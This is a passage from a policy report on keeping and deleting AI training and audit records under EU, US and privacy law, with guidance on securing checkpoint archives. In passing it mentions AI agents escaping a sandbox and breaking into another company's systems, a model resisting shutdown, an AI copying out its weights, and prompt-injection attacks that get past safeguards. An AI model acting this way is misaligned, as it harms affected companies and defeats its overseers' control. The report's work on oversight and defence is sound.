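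The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some duties for regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well. These include the provider's duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26(6). For some products, the deployer may therefore have to keep logs under the Act when the provider does not.

### Documents that can outlast the model

Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The documentation describes the system's design, training data and tests, and includes dated test logs. The provider must also keep its quality-management documents, its declaration that the system complies with EU law, and any decisions by outside certifiers. Each member state sets the rules for keeping these documents available if the provider goes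 bankrupt.

The list doesn't include the model itself, so a provider could delete the weights in the second year and still have all the required documents in the tenth. An investigator could then read the original test results but not run a new test. Cost is a poor reason to leave out the weights, because storing the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model for ten years would cost about $240 at the deep-archive price used earlier.

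Under Annex VII of the Act, an outside certifier that has exhausted other ways of checking compliance, such as reviewing documents, can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. This right applies during certification and creates no duty to keep the model afterwards.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Other duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. Article 53 requires these providers to document the training process, data and computing power. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained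 the power to enforce them in August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Neither article sets a retention period, so the Commission can ask for a model that the company no longer has.

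The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the periods. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It asks them to do the following:

- keep each version of the model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market
- keep descriptions of its architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after that date
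- keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years after the incident or after they wrote the document, whichever is later.

The Code's rules on safety reports are the closest it comes to requiring signatories to keep rollouts. For each relevant evaluation, a signatory gives the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which can include an agent's full sequence of actions. The AI Office can later ask for more, so a careful signatory would keep all its evaluation rollouts. The Code has no similar rule for rollouts from training.

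Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggests that internal auditors could test, for example, whether logging captures the relevant interactions. Such a test could reveal gaps in an agent's transcripts before anyone needs the missing entries to investigate an incident.

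#### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these duties apply only once a company places a model on the EU market or puts a system into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes a sandbox and acts in the real world, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system's intended purpose.

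The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never put that model on the market. The duty could still cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which a few of the agents used, if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by the time of the attack.

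The duty to keep logs covers some internal use, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, a developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU would have to keep logs. It would not normally have to do so if it used the same model to write code or run experiments.

### Evidence after a serious incident

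Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate serious incidents. Under Article 73(6), the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. For example, engineers who want to test a theory by retraining a faulty model may not overwrite the original until they have reported the plan.

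Article 73(6) gives evidence only limited protection. It restricts investigations that change the system, so a company could argue that wiping machines to contain an attack isn't covered. Once the company has told the authorities, the article no longer prevents the change. It doesn't require the company to keep checkpoints that its software would delete automatically. Because it applies to high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect until the delayed rules on those systems begin.

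The Omnibus added a broader power in Article 75a, which lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess the company's compliance with the Act. The power applies to the systems the Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The wording is broad enough to include weights, checkpoints and rollouts, although a company might object that records of pre-release training fall outside the Act.

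A company that disobeys such an order faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties for some failures, but not for disobeying a retention order. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends. If the company keeps its logs for only six months, they could be gone for the last four and a half of those years unless the AI Office sends an order early.

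### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

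SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but its main retention rule requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. It does not require them to keep the model, agent logs or training records behind those documents. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could ask for the full text of a risk assessment, but it might be impossible to repeat the tests.

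SB 53 covers some internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so officials learn about models that customers never see. Developers don't have to send the full assessments.

New York's legislature passed a stronger record-keeping rule in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the Act much closer to California's law and appear to have removed this rule. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, so the state will often hear of an incident while recent logs still exist.

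These state laws have no federal counterpart. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal rules on evidence apply to AI companies regardless, and can cover far more material than the AI laws do.

### Legal holds

A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting material that may be evidence. In US federal courts, it begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one or sent a letter. A developer that learns its agents have broken into another company's systems should expect a claim or an official inquiry, so the duty probably begins then. Letters and subpoenas make it harder for a company to argue that it didn't know a claim was likely. In the Hugging Face case, The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena some weeks after the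 15 states' demand.

The duty covers electronic information in any format that is relevant to the dispute. This can include weights, optimizer state, rollouts and agent logs, whether or not the company released the model. If the dispute is about how a model learned a behaviour, checkpoints from the middle of training could also be relevant.

Lawyers have to act quickly for a hold on a training run to work. The developer in the first example kept only about five hours of checkpoints. If its legal team sends a notice in the evening and an engineer reads it the next morning, the software will have replaced every checkpoint that existed when the notice went out. The developer needs a way to suspend deletion immediately, and a list of storage locations so that staff don't miss a copy.

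A hold need not cover everything, because the federal standard is reasonable steps to preserve evidence, in proportion to the case. In the earlier cost example, storing 244 evenly spaced checkpoints costs about 3% as much as storing all 7,600. A company could propose keeping only the smaller set, and would be wise to get the other side's agreement before deleting the rest.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic evidence it should have preserved because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the evidence disappeared. The heaviest penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to assume that the evidence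 was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The section covers records, documents and "tangible objects", which the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Yates v. United States* (2015) limited to objects used to record or preserve information. A disk of checkpoints would fit that description.

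A legal hold is a weak basis for an audit archive, because a company that expects no legal dispute can usually delete its rollouts on an ordinary schedule. A hold can also conflict with duties to delete personal data, as happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations.

### Which records the rules reach

| Rule | What it reaches | Minimum period | Models used only inside the company |
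|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Event logs from high-risk systems, including agents | Six months | Only in a high-risk use in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Documents only | Ten years | Only in a high-risk use in the EU |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the Code | Documents, incident information and samples of evaluation rollouts | Ten years for model documents, five for incidents | Usually not |
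| AI Act, Article 73(6) | A high-risk system, including its weights, against changes made during an investigation | Until the provider tells the authorities | Only in a high-risk use in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Any data or documents the AI Office orders a company to keep | Set by the order | Only for systems it supervises |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | Summaries of risk assessments, but no logs or models |
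| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly documents | Probably similar to California's | Probably similar to California's |
| US legal hold | Any relevant material, including checkpoints and optimizer state | Until the dispute ends | Yes |

None of these rules requires a developer to routinely keep released weights, intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state or training rollouts. An order or a legal hold can cover all of them, but only if it is in place before the company deletes them. The rules set a routine minimum retention period for agent logs only in high-risk uses, which don't include most coding and research agents.

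### What companies have promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, including some that the AI Act does not cover.

The mathematician Haggstrom discusses four reasons for the promise in *On model weight preservation*. Users may miss an old model, and researchers may want to compare it with newer ones. A model that expects to be shut down may behave dangerously to prevent it. Models may also have welfare that retirement could harm. Only the research reason is close to the purpose of an audit.

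The company needs only the final weights and the software to run them to bring an old model back for its users or for the model's own sake. Auditors also need the training and agent records described earlier. The promise covers only the weights, and it doesn't give outsiders a right to test them.

It's also unclear how much use is "significant". If Anthropic used the unreleased checkpoint from the January incident in only a few evaluations, it could delete the weights without breaking its promise.

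Haggstrom supports much of the reasoning but thinks Anthropic should not have made the commitment. If the company discovered after release that a model could help people build biological weapons, keeping the weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. But investigators would have the strongest reason to study that model, to learn why testing had missed the danger. The case for keeping the weights depends on how well the company can isolate them.

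Anthropic (2026) sets a separate goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap: to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. It wants to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated a model's training, which overlaps with what an auditor would check. But the public goal doesn't specify a retention period, and a monitoring system can work with records kept for only a few weeks. The goal also doesn't specify whether the records will include checkpoints or rollouts.

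Anthropic has been less definite about customer data. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company finished an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards against misuse. In May it decided not to set a new public goal, but said it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models and would explain its thinking publicly. The original goal also included making zero data retention safe as models become more capable.

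Another Anthropic project could help investigators prove which model produced a stored transcript. In October 2026, the company reported a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. To build it, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models process internally. It did this to detect attackers who tamper with a model, but investigators could also use the signatures, provided the company keeps both them and the weights.

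Other leading developers do not appear to have made an equivalent public promise to preserve weights. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested its removal, but did not commit to keeping the weights. Developers that publish their weights don't need to make such a promise, because anyone can keep a copy. Ai2 and EleutherAI also publish intermediate checkpoints, which give outsiders more to examine than Anthropic's promise does.

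Companies can also change their voluntary goals. Anthropic describes its roadmap as subject to change, and in October 2026 it retired a goal that included regular checks on a sample of its training data and rewards. It said the checks had found nothing its other reviews had missed.

California's SB 53 can make a large developer's promises to keep records binding. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote into that framework which checkpoints and rollouts it would keep, and for how long, the Attorney General could enforce the schedule, which is not automatically true of a promise in a blog post.

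## When retained records should be deleted

Rollouts and agent transcripts often contain personal data, and European law limits how long a company may keep it. A developer may break that law by saving everything for a future audit, but deleting records on request may destroy the evidence of an incident. Developers can search text and erase parts of it, but they cannot do this with a checkpoint.

### What the GDPR requires

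The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers information about anyone who can be identified. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not use it in ways that conflict with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes, and storage limitation allows the company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

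Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company delete their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or the company used the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include data a company needs to meet a legal obligation, bring or defend legal claims, or do scientific research.

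The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the national law of a member state, so an American court order does not qualify. The exception for legal claims has no such limit in its wording. The AI Act's requirement to keep some logs for at least six months will be a legal obligation once it applies, but data protection law takes precedence over it, so each law makes a partial exception for the other.

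The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, but none had become law by November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when pseudonymised data (data with direct identifiers removed) still counts as personal.

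The Council's text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb objects that companies could automatically claim an overriding "legitimate interest" in such use (*AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*). Even if noyb is right, a developer would still need a reason to keep old rollouts, because the limit on how long a company may store data is separate from the legal basis for using it.

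### Why "it may be useful later" is a weak purpose

Almost any record might be useful one day, so possible usefulness doesn't help decide which records to keep or when to delete them. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2022. The Hungarian internet provider Digi had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then forgotten to delete it. A hacker later gained access to the data of about 322,000 people. The court accepted that making the copy could be compatible with the reason Digi had collected the data, but ruled that Digi could not keep it for longer than the tests and repairs required.

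American regulators have taken a similar view of children's data. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle claims that, among other things, it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Amazon had argued that the recordings helped improve its speech recognition.

Keeping records is easier to defend when the developer has defined the audit purpose. For example, a developer could keep rollouts and their rewards for a fixed period after release so that its incident team can trace the causes of serious failures. It can then check whether each field serves that purpose. Investigators need the task, the model's reasoning and the separate rewards, but they rarely need the name or email address of the user whose request became a training task. When the period ends, the developer must delete the records or justify keeping them.

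### Whether a checkpoint contains personal data

A model checkpoint can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training text, even though it contains no list of people. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from its parameters, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, taking into account every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The developer also needs documents that support its claim of anonymity, such as the results of extraction attacks.

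The evidence on memorisation fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than the view of Hamburg's data protection authority, which had argued earlier in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data at all. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, some of which contained personal details. In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported recovering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

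A model is much less likely to memorise a private person's address, which may appear only once in its training data, than a famous book, which appears many times. The amount a model can memorise is also limited. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold about 450 GB, which is less than 1% of the 60 TB of pretraining text in the earlier example but enough for a great many names and addresses.

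A developer that claims its archive is anonymous has to test a range of checkpoints, not only the released model. Jagielski and colleagues found in 2022 that models gradually forget some examples as training continues, so a checkpoint from week four may reproduce an address that the finished model cannot. Borkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also start reproducing personal details it saw earlier in training after it trains on similar ones.

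### What unlearning can and cannot do

When someone asks a developer to remove their data from a model, the quickest response is to filter it out of the model's answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Unlearning changes the weights to remove the effect of particular examples, but only in the copy engineers run it on. Every other stored checkpoint made after the model was trained on those examples may still contain the data.

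Exact unlearning means retraining without the examples, ideally branching from the last checkpoint before training first used them. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead and is less reliable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, models still retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, the figure rose to 83%.

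Keeping checkpoints from before and after unlearning can also make the deleted text easier to recover. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) showed that someone who can compare the two models can extract more of that text than from the earlier model alone, in some cases twice as much. This worked even when the researchers had retrained the model without the text. An archive that holds both checkpoints needs stricter access rules than an archive with only one.

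Deleting the whole training record would also make it harder to prove that unlearning took place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* argues that training with or without an example can produce the same weights, so an auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether the example was removed. The auditor has to check how the developer produced the new model, which requires a record of the data and steps used.

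### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models as well as the data behind them. The photo app Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but kept them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without proper parental consent. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models built on customers' images.

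If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, a European regulator may order the company to erase the data set or the model itself, according to the European Data Protection Board's opinion.

The WW settlement covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Similar wording in an order against an AI developer would probably cover every checkpoint saved after the data entered training, and any models built from those checkpoints. A record of the data used at each training step would help the developer argue that earlier checkpoints fall outside the order. Without that record, the developer might have to destroy the whole run.

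An FTC deletion order can conflict with a legal hold in another case. These orders commonly let a company keep material that a government agency requests or that a law or court requires. A developer should work with the FTC and the court to resolve the conflict before deleting anything.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

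OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises. It kept the material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from the collection, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed handing over only the relevant conversations from that sample, but the magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the conversations.

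Auditors can use a random sample of records to estimate how common a behaviour is, which exposes much less personal data than keeping every record. A sample is a poor substitute for full records when they are investigating a single incident, because a sample of one conversation in a thousand would probably miss the incident.

### The 2026 dispute over customer data

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts hoping one will get past the safeguards.

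Anthropic deletes the stored text after 30 days unless its automated scans have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations flagged as potentially harmful, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Global Security Mag reports that Palantir pressed for irrevocable guarantees of zero retention before offering Anthropic's latest model through its software. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

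Some customers also have legal reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions rules on who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify its customers and change their contracts. On the other side, security consultant John Strand told Global Security Mag that companies already keep email and database logs for the same reasons. He recommends running an open-weight model on one's own machines for especially sensitive work.

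OpenAI proposed a different design in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, but its staff cannot read the text.
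4. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it and decides whether to share anything with OpenAI.

There is an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal after pressure from customers, but the 30-day rule remains the default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use its Fable models with zero retention for internal applications until the new system is ready.

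| Design | What it can detect | What it leaves for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, with each request checked separately | Misuse visible in one request | Whatever the customer's own software saved |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Patterns across requests and accounts | Full prompts and outputs for 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Patterns across related interactions | A category and severity at OpenAI; the text only at the customer |
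| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | Patterns across sessions and accounts within a rolling period | Text in the customer's cloud, under the customer's retention policy |

Customer-controlled storage works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief uses its stolen credentials, because the customer then has good reason to keep the text and share it. But if the customer is the attacker, it can delete the main evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not provide a forensic record, so the customer now has to keep the evidence.

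OpenAI's current rules allow it to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention. It must first notify the customer in writing, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. This helps with later activity but cannot recover text from before the change.

Zero retention also depends on which features a customer uses. OpenAI does not offer it for its agents service, where it keeps an agent's state until the customer deletes it. Files in OpenAI's hosted containers disappear when the container expires, so a customer may have an agent's messages but not the files it worked on. Business Standard reports that a Google feature that bases answers on Google Maps can keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

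### Ways to reconcile the duties

A developer can begin by replacing each user's name and account number with a random code and storing the table that links codes to people elsewhere. Investigators can still follow one user's actions through the logs without knowing who the user is. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's draft of July 2026, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The coded logs might therefore be anonymous for an outside auditor without the table, but they would still be personal data for the developer.

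Codes don't help when the text itself identifies someone. OpenAI has built a privacy filter that finds names, addresses and account numbers, as well as secrets such as passwords. But OpenAI admits that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. A filter can also remove evidence. If an attacker hid an instruction to send files to a certain email address, an investigator needs to know whether the agent later used that address. Replacing each address with its own consistent label preserves the connection.

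Passwords and access keys are an easier case, because a log, like an agent snapshot, needs only the credential's identifier.

Short default retention periods limit how much personal data builds up, and holds exempt important records from deletion. Anthropic's 30-day rule combines the two by keeping flagged conversations for longer. This works only if someone notices a problem before the records are deleted, so it suits routine customer traffic better than training rollouts, whose effects may appear months later.

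#### Destroying keys instead of files

Erasing one rollout from an archive can be awkward, because rollouts are cheaper to store in large files of thousands, and several backups may contain the same file. If the developer encrypts each rollout with its own key, it can instead destroy that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in offline backups. A key takes 32 bytes, so keys for the 50 million rollouts in the earlier example would take up only 1.6 GB.

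The encryption keys need to be stored separately, and their backups need to expire quickly. Otherwise, restoring an old key backup would make the deleted data readable again. Destroying a key also has no effect on unencrypted copies, such as an extract that an analyst saved. This method also makes evidence easier to destroy, because someone could make an entire archive unreadable in seconds. A legal hold therefore has to cover the keys as well as the files.

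If the developer deletes a rollout but keeps its hash, the hash tree that proves the archive is genuine will still match its published root. An auditor can see that a record is missing and where it was. But someone could guess a short text, such as a phone number, and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the developer should add a random number to each record before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the record.

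#### Sealing what the developer cannot yet delete

Sealed storage suits material that a developer must keep but has no current reason to read. The developer encrypts it, divides control of the key among several people and opens it only for stated reasons, such as a court order. OpenAI's separate store for the New York Times case worked similarly. Automated checks can sometimes replace human readers. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* describes using encryption and protected hardware to run safety checks while limiting access to the data. Sealing reduces the harm from keeping personal data, but storage still counts as processing under the GDPR, so the developer needs a lawful purpose and an end date.

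### One erasure request, step by step

Suppose Marta, who lives in Vienna, used an AI assistant to write about an illness and agreed to let the developer train on her conversations. The developer turned them into 12 reinforcement learning tasks, which produced 200 rollouts. The model first trained on one of these rollouts on day 70 of a 100-day run. Later, the assistant acted as an agent and booked a clinic appointment for her. Marta now withdraws her consent and asks the developer to erase everything.

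The developer confirms her identity, finds her code in the separate table and uses it to locate the tasks, rollouts and agent logs. It then checks whether any of them fall under a legal hold.

#### Weights

The archive holds 244 checkpoints. About 170 date from before day 70, so her conversations could not have affected them. The developer has to test the released model and the other 74 or so checkpoints for her details before deleting her text, because the best test is to give the model the start of a passage from it and see whether the model completes the rest.

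If the developer can't extract any of her personal data from the checkpoints by reasonable means, it can record the results and argue that the checkpoints contain none. If some checkpoints do reproduce her details, it could delete those and keep the rest. Retraining from the last checkpoint before day 70 would remove her data from the model entirely, but would cost about $30 million if the full run cost $100 million.

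#### Rollouts

Once the developer destroys the keys to the 12 tasks and 200 rollouts, nobody can exactly repeat the updates that used them. If each task contributed to one update, this affects at most 12 of the 244 intervals between checkpoints, and an investigator can still start from the checkpoint after each affected interval.

Many such requests would do far more damage. If 1,000 people each had 12 tasks spread evenly through the last 30 days, deleting those tasks would remove records from every interval in that period. Removing personal details before training avoids most of this problem, because the archive then holds the same cleaned text the model was trained on. If they are removed only from the archive, it no longer matches the training data.

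#### Agent logs

The developer erases Marta's messages and the details of the appointment, but can keep the model version, the tools used and rough times if these no longer identify her. If she or the clinic has made a claim about the booking, the developer can keep the entries it needs to answer that claim, but should seal them. Marta would have to ask the clinic about its own record of the appointment.

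#### Backups

Destroying the keys also makes the encrypted backups unreadable. For unencrypted backups, the UK's regulator accepts that data may remain until it is overwritten on the normal schedule, provided the organisation does not use it in the meantime. The developer also needs a short list of the codes for erased records, so that it can delete those records again if it restores an old backup.

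#### Where the conflict remains

The hardest case is a checkpoint that reproduces Marta's details and is the only one saved just before a dangerous behaviour appeared. If a lawsuit about that behaviour is under way, the developer can rely on the exception for legal claims. If nobody has discovered the behaviour yet, that exception is unlikely to apply. A general legitimate interest in safety is not enough, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. The developer would probably have to delete the checkpoint or show that the exception for scientific research covers it.

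## Protecting the archive and opening it to auditors

A checkpoint kept for investigators is also a working copy of a model that someone could steal. The 14 TB checkpoint in the earlier example would fit on one 22 TB hard drive. The developer has to protect such files for years and still be able to open them to outside auditors.

### What a thief gains from a stored checkpoint

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who has the weights could strip out these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. A thief who stole a checkpoint from before safety training would have no safeguards to remove. The earliest checkpoints are the least dangerous because the model can't yet do much, but auditors also need some of the most dangerous ones, which are capable and lack safeguards. Brundage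 and colleagues recommend testing such versions to find out how much harm a system could do if its safeguards failed.

A full checkpoint is more useful to a thief than the weights alone, because the optimizer state makes it easier to continue the training. An audit archive also puts the code, settings, data order and change logs in one place, and together these come close to a full description of how to repeat the training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers can protect their training methods, which can leak through code, documents and conversations. To defend against capable states, it recommends encrypting different kinds of knowledge separately, so that no insider can reach all of it. In an archive, the weights, code and rollouts would each need their own keys.

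The risk of theft depends more on the number of storage sites than on the number of checkpoints, because a thief who can open a vault can take any of the 244 checkpoints in it. If each site has a 0.5% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 2.5% with one site, 4.9% with two and 7.2% with three. The 0.5% is only an assumption, but each extra copy at a new site adds risk and so needs a reason. There is a good reason for a second site, since a fire at a single site could destroy all the evidence.

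### What changes when the weights are offline

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The table lists the measures that matter most for an archive. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to an archive |
|---|---|---|
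| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption; regular searches for stray copies; logs that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites; several people approve each copy; at most 20 people can make one |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; logs protected by hardware |
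| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; several people review everything that leaves it |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. This is a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels.

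RAND's security levels are hardest to reach for models that have to serve customers over the internet. An archive doesn't have to, so a developer can disconnect it from every network and encrypt its contents so that a thief who copies a file can't load it. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts each tensor of a model with a different key. A developer using such a format could decrypt one layer for an auditor and keep the rest encrypted.

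If the archived weights are encrypted, an attacker would have to steal the keys or reach the weights while they are unencrypted. They are unencrypted when the training program saves them and again when an investigator runs them, so an archive that nobody opens is much easier to protect than one in regular use.

Stronger security also changes the earlier cost estimates. At level 3, RAND calls for weights to be kept on machines that no other organisation shares. This rules out ordinary cloud storage, though a developer might argue that encrypted files are safe in the cloud if it keeps the keys elsewhere. If the developer buys its own hardware, one copy of the 244 full checkpoints would need 156 drives, which would cost about €87,000 at January 2026 prices. Guards, buildings and staff would probably cost far more.

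### Copies, keys and logs

The developer first needs an inventory of every copy, with its location, its hash and who can open it. The developer should also search regularly for copies missing from the inventory, like the checkpoint OpenAI found six days after its lockdown. RAND stresses that one badly protected copy can defeat otherwise excellent security.

#### Splitting the key

If one person holds the key to the archive, that person can open the archive secretly or lose the key. Threshold cryptography splits the key into parts so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that over five years each holder has a 10% chance of losing their part and a 5% chance of having it stolen.

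| Parts needed to open the archive | Chance that nobody can open it | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five holders, each with the whole key | 0.001% | 23% |
| Two of three parts | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of five parts | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five parts | 41% | Almost zero |

A three-of-five split protects well against both loss and theft. But the calculation assumes that losses and thefts are independent, and five holders who use the same faulty software could all lose their parts to one attack.

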